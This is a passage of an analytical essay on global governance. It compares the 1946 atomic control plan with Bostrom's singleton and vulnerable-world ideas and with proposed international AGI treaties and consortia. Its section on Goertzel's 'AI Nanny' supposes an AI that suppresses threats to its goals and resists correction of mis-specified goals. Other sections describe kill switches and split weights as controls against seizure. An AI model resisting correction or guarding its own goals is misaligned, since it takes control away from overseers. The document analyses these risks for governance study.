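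Of these causes, Stalin's bomb programme and the intrusiveness of the design seem the most important, because each would probably have been enough by itself. American reluctance seems almost as important. It might have wrecked the plan even if Stalin had been willing, but he was not, so this was never tested. Oppenheimer's view was similar. In a 1948 article quoted in *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales 2026), he called Soviet non-cooperation "a most essential part of a true answer", but thought that Americans should also ask why they had failed at something so important to them.

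### Would a different order have helped?

Neither side could have accepted the other's timetable. Gromyko's timetable would have left the United States without its bombs, facing a much larger Soviet army and unable to know whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb. Congress would not have allowed this. Baruch had promised the Senate no treaty and no disclosures without safeguards.

A more even exchange was conceivable. The United States could have stopped making bombs on the day the Authority began to survey Soviet uranium, and inspectors could have entered both countries together. This would have done little military harm to the United States at first, because it had only about seven bombs in January 1946. But that number was a closely guarded secret, and the planners who wrote one American war plan that month assumed there were 196. Inspectors would have discovered how weak the monopoly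 was, and the United States would have lost much of the diplomatic advantage it hoped the monopoly would bring.

American politics also made it harder to adopt a looser timetable. In December 1945 the State Department drafted a plan that let one stage begin before the previous one was complete. That month, Secretary of State James Byrnes presented a proposal in Moscow that omitted key passages on the stages. Truman was upset, and Byrnes had to restore them.

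A fairer order probably would not have changed the result, because Stalin was committed to the bomb, but it would have been a better test of Soviet intentions. Oppenheimer had wanted a proposal that would reveal whether the Soviet leaders were willing to cooperate. Baruch's proposal could not reveal this, because even a Soviet government that wanted international control had good reasons to refuse his terms.

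Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that the United States and the Soviet Union could have agreed more easily if they had been equal in both nuclear and conventional power, because they could then have given up similar things at the same time. They consider this a distant possibility, as they do a Soviet Union content to be the junior power or leaders far more worried about an arms race. They add that even a signed agreement might soon have broken down, because monitoring was difficult and politics were changing fast.

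### Did the narrow remit reduce resistance?

The plan did get a hearing because its remit was narrow. A great power officially proposed that an international body should control its most powerful weapon, and forty governments voted for a version of the idea. Neither would probably have happened in the 1940s with a plan for full world government. But most of the forty had no atomic industry to surrender, so they would have given up little. Britain, which voted for the plan in 1946, tested its own bomb in 1952.

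The two countries that mattered most, the United States and the Soviet Union, tied atomic control to wider political and military questions. Henry Stimson, the wartime secretary of war, had at one time wanted the Soviet Union to liberalise its political system in exchange for atomic cooperation. Groves held that the United States could give up the bomb only after an enforceable ban on war. Baruch said in his speech that before a country gave up a "winning" weapon, it would need guarantees against biological weapons and gas, and perhaps against war itself. Soviet diplomats tied the atomic talks to general disarmament. This was sensible, because the bomb's value to the United States depended on the size of the Soviet army. Neither government could settle the atomic question without considering the rest of its defences, even though what the Authority could control would be limited.

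Later events suggest that states accept an international authority more because its powers are limited than because it covers only one technology. In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace, a programme to share civilian nuclear technology with countries that promised not to build weapons. It led in 1957 to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which was far weaker than the authority proposed in the atomic plan. Neither superpower had to give up its bombs or open its weapons plants to join. The Soviet Union had at first dismissed Atoms for Peace as propaganda, but it became a founding member of the agency.

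The comparison is imperfect because some of the change in attitude must have had other causes. By 1957 Stalin was dead, both superpowers had large arsenals, and, as Summerscales notes, uranium had turned out to be too plentiful for anyone to control every mine. The weaker terms also had a drawback. According to Summerscales, some of the countries that received civilian help under Atoms for Peace, including India and Pakistan, went on to build bombs.

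## Can Bostrom's singleton be minimal?

Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) gives a singleton two powers. It could prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it could control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. An agency with these powers might still do very little. The Atomic Development Authority, which would have owned the world's uranium mines but been unable to defend any of them, would have had neither power.

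A world government is only one kind of singleton. Bostrom also counts a world dictatorship and a superintelligent machine too strong for anyone to thwart. Even a moral code could qualify, if its followers treated one another so much better than outsiders that everyone eventually found it worth adopting. A singleton could also contain many people pursuing their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, rather than a single mind. All these kinds of singleton can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races, in which each party does what seems best for itself and everyone ends up worse off.

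Bostrom (2004) wrote in *The Future of Human Evolution* that a singleton could be "a rather minimalist structure" that did not much disrupt its inhabitants' lives. A year later he suggested that a superintelligent machine could act as a singleton almost undetectably, enforcing a few background conditions such as security. He warned against assuming that it would have the vices of large human bureaucracies, including the tendency to expand their own powers.

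### Powers used and powers held

These claims about minimalism are compatible with the definition, which concerns what a singleton would be able to do rather than what it would do from day to day. Bostrom's case for a permissive singleton depends on its reserve powers. He argues that it need not prohibit novelty and experiment, because it could still intervene later if some development turned malignant.

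The singleton would need that capacity even when nothing threatened it. To stop an internal threat, it would have to learn of the threat early, which means watching people or at least being able to. It would have to be stronger than any coalition of its subjects, including the former great powers, and it would need an income that they could not cut off. A threat to its supremacy could also come from almost anywhere. If a new religion had enough followers to bring the singleton down, a court could not rule that the religion was outside the singleton's remit, as it could for an authority over uranium.

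The job Bostrom had in mind in 2004 was also large. He feared that unrestrained competition might eventually favour beings that worked without pause, or that had no consciousness, over beings that enjoyed their lives. A singleton could prevent this by taxing the two groups differently and perhaps by banning the most dangerous kinds of being. It might need only a few rules, but those rules would govern who could come into existence and how much of their earnings they could keep.

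Philosophers in the republican tradition, such as Philip Pettit, reject the idea that a power nobody uses does no harm, because they think a person with a master is unfree even if the master never interferes. A defender of the singleton might reply that liberal states also hold great powers in reserve, such as conscription and emergency rule, and that people still reasonably call those states limited. But a liberal state has neighbours, and Bostrom accepts, much as Caplan does, that the subjects of a bad singleton would have no neighbours to rescue them or show them a better society. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might partly make up for this by deliberately keeping a variety of societies within it. Those societies would exist only with its permission, however, and he thinks that surveillance and mind-control technologies might make a singleton permanently stable.

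The most promising candidate for a minimal singleton is probably a democratic one with a strict constitution. The single agency at the top could be a procedure that requires several independent bodies to agree before anyone uses force. The singleton's restraint would then depend on more than its own good intentions, but it would act more slowly, and some of the dangers Bostrom wants a singleton to handle would leave very little time to respond.

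### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom (2019) describes those dangers in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law. The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake. And people's motives vary so widely that a few people, whom Bostrom calls the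 "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop in global GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

He describes four types of vulnerability, which call for different remedies.

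**Easy nukes (Type-1).** Suppose that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, the few who would do it. In a world of eight billion, that means at least 8,000 people. If each of them tried to destroy a city and the police stopped 99%, the world would still lose 80 cities. The remedy is preventive policing that stops practically everyone who tries.

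In a **safe first strike (Type-2a)** scenario, only states or other very powerful groups can do the damage, but they have strong incentives to do it. If submarines were easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, a country that struck first might destroy its enemy and survive, so each side would be afraid to wait. Bostrom notes that a race to build superintelligence could work similarly, forcing a leading developer to choose between launching an unsafe system and falling behind a more reckless rival. The remedy is global governance. Domestic surveillance would help little and might do harm, because the bloodiest wars have depended on states with firm control over their own populations.

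In the **"worse global warming"** scenario (Type-2b), millions of people each do a little damage for ordinary reasons such as money or convenience, and the total is devastating. Preventing this also requires global governance, to make every state do its share. It usually wouldn't require intense surveillance, because pollution builds up slowly and a government can punish polluters afterwards.

In a **"surprising strangelets" (Type-0)** case, a technology has a hidden flaw, and even careful, well-coordinated people go ahead with it because they have misjudged the risk. In 1954, American scientists underestimated the yield of a hydrogen bomb test, expecting 6 megatons instead of 15, because they wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. Neither policing nor global governance directly solves this problem. A singleton might be more cautious than competing states, but its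 mistakes would affect everyone.

Some dangers would need both policing and global governance. If one person could release a germ that killed billions, every state would have to watch its citizens, and any state that declined would put the others at risk. Bostrom compares a state that declined because its constitution protected privacy, even one that governed well otherwise, to a failed state that shelters pirates. If it were forced to comply, such a state would formally keep its sovereignty over everything except the dangerous technology, but it would lose the right to decide how its police treated its people.

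The real atomic bomb is mostly an example of the first-strike problem. Its ingredients are scarce, so the atomic plan could concentrate on mines and large plants. If people could have made the bomb from glass and batteries, inspecting mines and factories would not have exposed them. An authority with the same purpose, preventing atomic explosions, would have had to look inside every home.

### How far Bostrom narrows it

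Bostrom thinks the hypothesis supports only the capacity to suppress activities that a very large majority strongly opposes, and to solve international coordination problems where failure would devastate civilisation. The hypothesis does not require the global institution to be able to make states cooperate on anything else.

This does limit the institution's purpose, ruling out, for instance, using the hypothesis to justify a world minimum wage. But Bostrom's list of what the capacity should include is still long: preventing wars between great powers, suppressing arms races in weapons of mass destruction, regulating the development of potential black balls and managing the worst environmental problems. An institution able to stop the United States and China from fighting could probably make them do many other things as well. Someone would also have to decide in advance, often on poor evidence,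 which technologies might kill 15% of humanity, and would in effect be setting the institution's remit.

The minimal singleton doesn't require states' consent either. Bostrom says that, for the purposes of the hypothesis, one superpower dominant enough to impose a solution in an emergency would suffice. This would deal with the difficulty of compelling strong states, but without their agreement the charge of tyranny would be much harder to answer. He is doubtful about waiting for a voluntary agreement. Decades of effort have brought only limited nuclear disarmament, even though all sides accepted that the danger was real, and a new danger might allow much less time.

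He also discusses less drastic measures. Instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes DNA, governments could restrict the work to a few closely monitored providers that make it to order. This resembles the atomic plan's control of a few dangerous plants, and would leave most people's lives alone. Bostrom recommends starting with such measures, but points out that they protect against only some dangers, and perhaps only for a time. They work as long as the dangerous step requires something scarce.

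### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what policing might require when nothing is scarce. Everyone wears a "freedom tag", a device around the neck with cameras and microphones pointing in every direction. It continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI software identifies what the wearer's hands are doing and which objects are nearby. If something looks suspicious, the software sends the feed to an officer, who can question the wearer through the tag or send an inspector, a drone or a police unit. People may take the tag off only in places with enough other sensors, which would include most buildings and vehicles. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names as a reminder of the other uses such a system could have.

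Bostrom writes that monitoring everybody would take less than 1% of world GDP if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year. In 2019 the world produced about $88 trillion for 7.7 billion people, or roughly $11,400 each, so the system would have cost about $1.1 trillion, or 1.2% of GDP. Adjusting for lower prices in poorer countries raises output per person to more than $17,000 and lowers the share to about 0.8%. By 2025 the unadjusted share had also fallen to just under 1%. Bostrom is therefore right that the world could afford the system at that price, although whether it takes less than 1% of GDP depends on the measure and the year.

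The $140 is a hypothetical price, and the true cost would depend heavily on false alarms. If the software wrongly flagged each person once a month and an officer took five minutes to check, the world would need more than four million full-time officers for the false alarms alone. In a country that produces $1,000 per person a year, the average cost of $140 would be 14% of output, so richer countries would have to cover much of it. A permanent transfer on that scale would look a lot like the power of taxation in Bostrom's definition of a singleton.

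Bostrom adds that at $140 the system might save money overall, because it would nearly eliminate many forms of crime and reduce spending on police, courts and prisons. But this saving depends on using the system for ordinary law enforcement. If it were used only to prevent catastrophe, it would save none of this money, so every finance ministry would have a reason to widen its use.

A milder version might require only people on a list of suspects to wear the tags, though this would work only if the list included nearly everyone who might attack. Under another, governments might lock up anyone with more than a 1% chance of trying to destroy a city, which could mean imprisoning about a hundred innocent people for each real plotter. Bostrom thinks the public might well support this after a few cities had been destroyed.

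### Turnkey totalitarianism

The system could also stay on standby until a danger appeared. Bostrom argues that governments would have to build it in advance, because it would take years to set up and a newly published discovery might leave only days or hours to respond. He calls such a system "turnkey totalitarianism" and acknowledges that building it creates a risk even if nobody intends to use it.

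Bostrom's proposed safeguard is "structured transparency". Several independent parties would have to approve before the system could operate. Each official would see only the information needed for a particular decision, with names and faces removed where possible. Bostrom thinks cryptography and machine learning might make the system highly effective at its official purpose and "somewhat resistant" to other uses. He leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve this, and notes that others might copy the surveillance without the safeguards.

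Structured transparency would protect people fairly well against a corrupt officer or a single ambitious agency. It would do less against a government that could replace all the parties whose permission it needed, and under a singleton it is hard to see who could remain independent of the highest authority. Requiring permission also conflicts with speed. If the system must stop an attack within minutes, the parties cannot deliberate over each alert, so they would have to approve general rules in advance. The definition of suspicious behaviour would then matter most, and if it changed from bomb-making to political organising, the same cameras could be used to detect that instead.

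The physicist Michael Nielsen is more hopeful about what good design might achieve. His *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) proposes research into "provably beneficial surveillance", which would suppress catastrophic risks while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as today's. By "provably" he means very strong safeguards, with mathematical proofs only where they are possible. He observes that most surveillance systems have had little outside oversight and have seldom divided the work among people with different motives, so many possible designs are untried. He is also surprised by how little harm Apple, Google and the US National Security Agency seem to have done with the information they hold. Their record is weaker evidence for a world system, because all three are subject to courts they do not control, and the two companies also face competitors.

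### Hanson's objection and others

The economist Robin Hanson replied to an early version of Bostrom's paper in a blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018). Bostrom had said little about the drawbacks of stronger government because they were already well known, but Hanson thought that anyone looking for unfamiliar benefits of government should look equally hard for unfamiliar harms. He also doubted the popular view that small groups are becoming able to do ever more damage, since he had seen no data showing such a trend for guns, germs, hacking or anything else. Finally, he applied the lawyers' warning that "bad cases make bad law" to unlikely disasters, since it may be very hard to weigh those that call for more government against those that call for less.

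The lack of a trend does not refute the hypothesis, which is about what technology will eventually make possible. Nielsen gives the example of Admiral William Leahy, an explosives expert who was sure that the atomic bomb would never go off. His experience was a poor guide to a discovery in nuclear physics. But Hanson's point does weaken the case for building a panopticon now, because the drawbacks would begin at once and nobody knows whether the danger will ever come. Bostrom answers that clear evidence may come too late, but he leaves open whether the benefits would outweigh the drawbacks overall. Some critics miss this. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, a commenter complained that an essay had treated Bostrom as an advocate of measures he was only analysing. Another point raised there was that surveillance is only one defence against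 a biological black ball, and that very good vaccines or protective equipment might also be enough.

Hanson later suggested one of the unfamiliar harms he had asked for. In *Will World Government Rot?*, he points out that software, legal codes and firms tend to grow more tangled and harder to change as they age. Competition eventually replaces old firms and programs, but nothing would replace an old world government. He asks, without answering, whether keeping global institutions very simple, with few parts that depend on one another, would be enough to prevent this. If so, that would be a good reason to prefer a minimal singleton to a larger one. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he adds that a world government of any familiar kind would probably be too incompetent to last long. He worries more about a much better-run one with bad goals, which might be very good at preventing rivals from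 emerging.

The astronomer Milan Ćirković objects that surveillance could create some of the people it is meant to catch. *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* names this effect after a character in Liu Cixin's *The Three-Body Problem*, a scientist who turns against humanity after Red Guards kill her father. If oppression radicalises people, a panopticon would enlarge the apocalyptic residual, and governments would respond with more surveillance, which would radicalise more people. Ćirković instead proposes mapping possible technologies in advance, so that researchers could avoid the dangerous ones, and opposing totalitarian movements.

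A novel is weak evidence for the size of this effect, and an argument of Bostrom's suggests that the effect may not matter much. Nobody knows whether it would take one attacker or 100,000 to devastate civilisation with some future weapon. If each power of ten in between is about equally likely, halving the number of potential attackers reduces the risk by only 5% or 10%. By the same reasoning, doubling their number would raise the risk only modestly. If Ćirković's proposed map were a good guide to the world's most dangerous undiscovered technologies, it would be very useful to the people he is worried about. He still accepts that in an unlucky enough world something like Bostrom's panopticon might be necessary.

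### A singleton run by a machine

Many of these worries are about human rulers, who grow corrupt, want more power and die. In a 2012 article in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel considered handing the job to a machine, which he called an "AI Nanny". It would be somewhat, but not overwhelmingly, more intelligent than humans. It would be built to hold back dangerous technologies, above all the runaway development of superintelligence, until people understood them better.

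Goertzel proposed building several limits into the Nanny's goals. It would be strongly inhibited from changing those goals, rapidly increasing its own intelligence, or doing anything that most people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand. It would also have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. This fixed term, which is unusual for a singleton, partly addresses the fear of a permanent regime, although the successor would have no such limit unless someone gave it one.

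The Nanny would not be minimal, however. Goertzel wanted to connect it to a worldwide surveillance system and give it control of a huge number of robots. Besides preventing catastrophe, it would help abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity. It would also suppress any technology that threatened its ability to pursue its goals, a power very close to the first in Bostrom's definition. A Nanny with fewer goals would still need most of the surveillance and some means of force.

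Replacing human rulers with a machine would also shift the risk of tyranny to the time when the machine is built. An honest machine with the right goals might hold enormous powers for two centuries and never misuse them. But developers cannot yet reliably give an AI system exactly the goals they intend, and a Nanny with slightly wrong goals would resist correction because its designers would have built it to resist changes to its goals. Governments would also have to agree on who should build it and what most people would oppose, which brings back the problem of consent. If they did not agree, the choice might fall to whoever finished first. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers whether the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government without anyone planning it.

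## What would an international AGI consortium own, forbid and decide?

Under plans for an AGI consortium, a treaty rather than a race would determine who builds AGI. In some of these plans, the consortium would run the only laboratory in the world legally allowed to build it. A related plan would create a body whose only job is to stop others from building AGI.

These bodies would need a way to recognise forbidden work, and the plans use a FLOP threshold, a legal limit on the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) that a developer may use to train an AI model. During training, computers adjust billions of numbers, the model's weights, until the model does its tasks well. Training the most capable models takes thousands of specialised chips, and groups of chips that large use a lot of electricity and are hard to hide. These groups are AI's closest equivalent to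 the uranium separation plants that the Atomic Development Authority would have owned.

### MAGIC

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a consortium that would be the only institution in the world legally allowed to develop advanced AI. It would work in one highly secure facility, and its member governments would ban everyone else from training models with more than a set amount of computation. They suggested a limit of 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP).

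They rejected the milder idea of auditing finished models, because a system's abilities might grow quickly during training. The board of consultants had used similar reasoning in 1946 when it chose to control uranium from the mine onwards.

Member governments would order cloud companies, which rent computing power to most AI developers, to refuse any job above the limit. Hausenloy and colleagues thought this would need no new domestic monitoring, since cloud companies already track the size of the jobs they run. Members would check one another's enforcement. Later, members would also keep a directory of advanced chips and stop exporting them to countries that stayed out of the consortium or broke its rules.

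Inside the facility, scientists would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023. They would try to match that ability using designs that people could understand and keep within limits, and would build something stronger only after proving the first models safe. If they could not, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough.

The secrecy would be extreme. Scientists would work in separate compartments, undergo checks on their private lives, face prison for leaks and accept a ban on similar work after they left. Oppenheimer, by contrast, had wanted the atomic laboratories to work openly. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, the wartime bomb programme, as evidence that a large project can keep its secrets. It employed 130,000 people at its peak, but they included Soviet spies, which makes it an awkward example. Still, there is a good reason for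 the secrecy. If MAGIC found a way to get GPT-4's abilities out of a much smaller model, anyone who stole the method could apply it to a large model and get something far more powerful.

Any state could join and share the benefits. The first would come from narrow systems for scientific problems, such as finding new medicines, and sharing a discovery with one more country costs almost nothing. If MAGIC later built safe general-purpose systems, members would divide the economic gains fairly, by a method still to be worked out. Access to the research would be much narrower, because Hausenloy and colleagues accept that wide participation conflicts with security. Most members would therefore have to trust a laboratory whose work they could not see.

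The proposal has no voting rules and does not specify who would appoint MAGIC's director or who would decide that a model was safe enough to release, which might be the organisation's most important decision. Hausenloy and colleagues explicitly set aside political feasibility and the laws a ban would need. They imagine that the United States and a few other countries might adopt national bans, which could grow into a treaty. Leaving out these details is reasonable in a first sketch, but it does not answer the charge of infeasibility.

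They also acknowledged that a single laboratory might make slower progress than several with different ideas, so they mentioned a network of fewer than ten laboratories as an alternative. They noted too that the limit would work only while computing power remained a good guide to how capable a model was.

Their stated aim in 2023 was to manage advanced AI carefully without banning it entirely. By September 2026, one of the three, Miotti, was urging governments to ban superintelligence now instead of waiting for another warning (*Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, 2026). He could consistently hold both positions, since a joint laboratory could still work on weaker systems under such a ban.

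### Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI"

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out voting rules and a draft treaty in plain English. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, published it in January as work in progress, and the author expects many of the details to be wrong. The exact numbers are still useful because they let readers work out who would control what.

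The model for the consortium is Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States had the money and technology to build a system alone in the early 1960s, but it wanted a joint one, largely to win over developing countries during the Cold War. In 1964 it signed interim agreements with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. Members invested money and received satellite service, a return on their investment and free access to the technical data.

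Votes depended on use of the system, which members first estimated from international telephone traffic. This gave the United States 60.1%, and its share could not fall below 50.5%. But fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5% from other members, so the Americans had to win some European votes. If members had not agreed on certain matters, including budgets and launches, within 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5%, the combined share of Canada, Australia and Japan. In practice, members took most decisions unanimously. The network covered every continent by 1969. Under the permanent agreements of 1973, the American share could not exceed 40%.

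Intelsat is good evidence that a great power will sometimes share control of a strategic technology it could have kept to itself, but weaker evidence that it would accept a monopoly on AGI. Armed forces set up their own satellite systems outside Intelsat, so no member had to rely on it for defence. Forethought accepts that AGI has more important military uses, but points out that the United States also depends more on its allies for AGI, especially for chips, than it did for satellites.

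### Members and votes

The AGI project would have nine founding members. Five of them, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence as the Five Eyes. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are essential to the supply of advanced chips. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, but Forethought leaves it out of the founding group to make China more likely to join. Forethought assumes that the United States would not accept China as a founder, but China could buy a share later. Forethought admits that such a small group would be unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's people.

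The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries "in good standing", meaning they had not attacked members or trained very large models without permission. Half of that 10% would be split equally among these countries and half by population. Other governments and very large companies could buy the remaining 23% in stages, but only governments would get votes.

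Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. In the main proposal, major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. These would include which company should build AGI, what limits to place on the AGI's values and loyalties, when to deploy a model, whether to release its weights, and whether a country was in good standing.

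The draft treaty leaves out the requirement that two-thirds of the founders agree, which could let the United States make even major decisions alone. If companies without votes bought all of the last 23% of the shares, only 77% would carry votes. The United States would have 52 of those 77, or 67.5%, which is just over two-thirds and would be enough unless the treaty counted the nonvoting shares as opposition. With the founders' rule, it would also need the support of five of the other eight founders.

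The list of major decisions does not mention changes to the FLOP threshold, which Forethought expects the organisation to revise over time. If revising the threshold counted as an ordinary decision, one country could change the project's remit on its own. A final draft could easily fix this, but the omission shows that it is still easy to overlook who defines the remit, a question the atomic plan left open.

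### What the project would own and ban

The project would own its models and inventions, but would hire one or more existing companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build them. It would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt, so that it could get far enough ahead of any rival to slow down at dangerous moments. Forethought acknowledges that this would bring AGI sooner and accepts that drawback. It says that, on current trends, the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. Governments might refuse to spend ten times that on one project.

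Members could not train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times MAGIC's limit, unless the project approved it and checked that the model would not be able to do much AI research by itself. The ban on rivals is therefore close to a licensing system. A company might still get permission to train a huge model for a harmless purpose, but nobody outside the project could lawfully build one that might lead to superintelligence.

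The treaty could not bind countries that did not sign it, so Forethought relies on the benefits they would lose by staying out. A country not in good standing would get no share of the profits, no access to the project's models and no AI-related trade with members. It also would not be covered by the members' promise not to use AI to violate other countries' sovereignty, which makes the promise an implicit threat to the countries it excludes.

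Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If the technology allowed, each founder would also keep one part of the encrypted weights, and two-thirds of the founders would have to combine their parts to unlock a model. These measures are meant to stop the United States from taking the project for itself once AGI exists.

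The atomic plan's balance of plants among countries would only have given rivals time to catch up if one country seized the plants on its soil. A kill switch would act faster, but a government with soldiers in the building might be able to disable it, and a model has to be unlocked somewhere to run. The safeguards would probably be better at revealing a seizure than at preventing one.

Like Intelsat's first agreements, the arrangement would be temporary. Members would have to agree on permanent terms within five years of building AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. The United States gave up its majority in Intelsat on a similar timetable. It would have much less reason to give up a majority this time if the project had already given it most of the control over AGI.

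### Why prefer an international project?

Forethought tentatively prefers this design to a project run by the US government alone, by private companies or by the United Nations.

An American government project would leave one country, and perhaps one leader, in control of superintelligence. Partner countries in an international consortium would probably insist on checks, because each would fear losing power to the others. They would also bring money, chips and skilled people, which might lengthen the project's lead. The drawbacks are more bureaucracy and more places for secrets to leak.

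Regulated private companies would be less centralised and probably more inventive. But they would compete, and a company with rivals close behind cannot easily stop for a few months to investigate a worrying result. Forethought is least sure about this comparison, because a monopoly might make worse decisions and would concentrate a great deal of power.

A project led by the United Nations would have more legitimacy and a better chance of including China. Forethought considers it less feasible, more likely to need concessions to authoritarian governments, and vulnerable to deadlock in the Security Council, as happened with the atomic plan. However, Forethought concedes that leaving China out could lead to a race or a conflict.

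On this view, most of the benefit would come from having a monopoly on AGI, at least for a time, and from keeping the leading country from becoming a dictatorship. The American majority is meant to make the plan acceptable to the US government, but it makes it harder to achieve both because it weakens the check on that government.

### A council that would only forbid

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, does not want anyone to build AGI yet, including an international consortium. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains the institute's draft treaty. The treaty would stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people kept using existing AI. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody knows how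 to give a very advanced AI the right goals, and that a regulator or international body would know no better than a company.

An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement. The Council would act by consensus, and either country could veto decisions by the technical staff who ran the system day to day. Other countries could join the treaty and recommend changes, but the two Council members could amend it for everyone and would decide whether to admit others to the Council.

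The treaty would sort training runs by size:

- **Above 10²⁴ FLOP**, training would be illegal, apart from exceptions that the technical staff might allow for things like medical technology and self-driving cars.
- **Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP**, developers would have to submit their code and data in advance and use only methods on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to give written permission.
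- **Below 10²² FLOP**, anyone could train a model without asking.

The upper limit is the same as MAGIC's. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already passed it, and many of them were free to download. Scher and colleagues did not think anyone could stop people from using these, so they proposed a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on training them further.

Governments would have 120 days to find every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s and move it to a monitored site. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Owners would keep their chips and could use them to run existing models, but inspectors would have continuous access.

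The 16-chip limit is consistent with the limits on training. Sixteen H100s running at half of their maximum speed can do about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ low-precision operations a second. At that rate they would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ in two years. Somebody with a hidden cluster just below the chip limit could therefore complete a small unreported run, but an illegal one would take at least two years. The same cluster would take 2,000 years to reach Forethought's limit of 10²⁷.

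Scher and colleagues' treaty would treat any unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer said it was for. This rule would avoid arguments about intentions in much the same way as the atomic plan.

Scher and colleagues would restrict research itself, whereas Oppenheimer had opposed a ban on bomb design work. The restrictions would cover research on better general training methods, training across scattered computers, and faster or more efficient AI chips. Governments would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing the prohibited parts of this research. Without these restrictions, they argue, better methods would keep reducing the number of chips needed for a dangerous model.

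To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and track where they worked. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Scientists could still freely research particular applications, such as drug discovery. The council would own nothing, but it would interfere more in scientists' lives than Forethought's project, which would own the world's most powerful models.

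If a member suspected an illegal site, it could ask for an inspection, and the host country would have to open the site within 24 hours. But the Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of itself, a power much like the veto that Baruch tried to abolish. To compensate, both countries would run their own intelligence efforts and receive everything the technical staff learned. Any member could also act against a violator without the Council's permission. It would normally start with sanctions, but as a last resort it could sabotage or bomb a data centre. The Council would review the action afterwards.

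The treaty would have no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once researchers had a several-year record of solving safety problems and broadly agreed on how to make superintelligence safe. Another condition they suggest is a cautious development project under global monitoring, so a consortium could eventually replace the ban. A country could leave with a year's notice, but only after giving up or disabling its large clusters, and other countries could still attack it if it tried to build superintelligence.

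In drafting the agreement in 2025, Scher and colleagues assumed that running existing models could not greatly speed up AI research. That assumption looks weaker now that AI systems do a growing share of the research, so a treaty signed today would also have to control what people did with existing models. The draft warns that such controls would be more invasive.

### The case for having no authority

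Bostrom, who developed the idea of the singleton, has also described an arrangement with no global authority. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes that companies build AGI under the laws of the country where they are based, while people and governments around the world buy shares in them. He says he does not have very high conviction in the model and wants it available for comparison. He intends it mainly for the period before full superintelligence.

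In one version, a single American company would sell shares to anyone, including rival governments, perhaps up to 20% per country. The US government could still block an unsafe product or stop the company from training a new model, but it would promise not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell. The company would put some of its data centres abroad so that the US government could not seize everything if it broke these promises.

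Bostrom mainly argues that property law already exists and powerful people already have an interest in defending it. A treaty organisation would take years to negotiate, need huge amounts of public money and rest on untested rules. AI companies would probably resist it as well. *Open global investment comparisons and critique*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, rates AI companies' likely openness to an Intelsat-style project as low, and to a system of several publicly owned companies as medium to high. These ratings are partly Bostrom's opinions and partly guesses added in the commentary.

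Bostrom also argues that shareholding would be fairer than a national project. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. If Americans shared a national project equally and everyone else got nothing, the coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide. The comparison works reasonably well for profits but less well for power, because Bostrom suggests that some shares might carry 1,000 votes and others only one. Control could then be far more concentrated than ownership.

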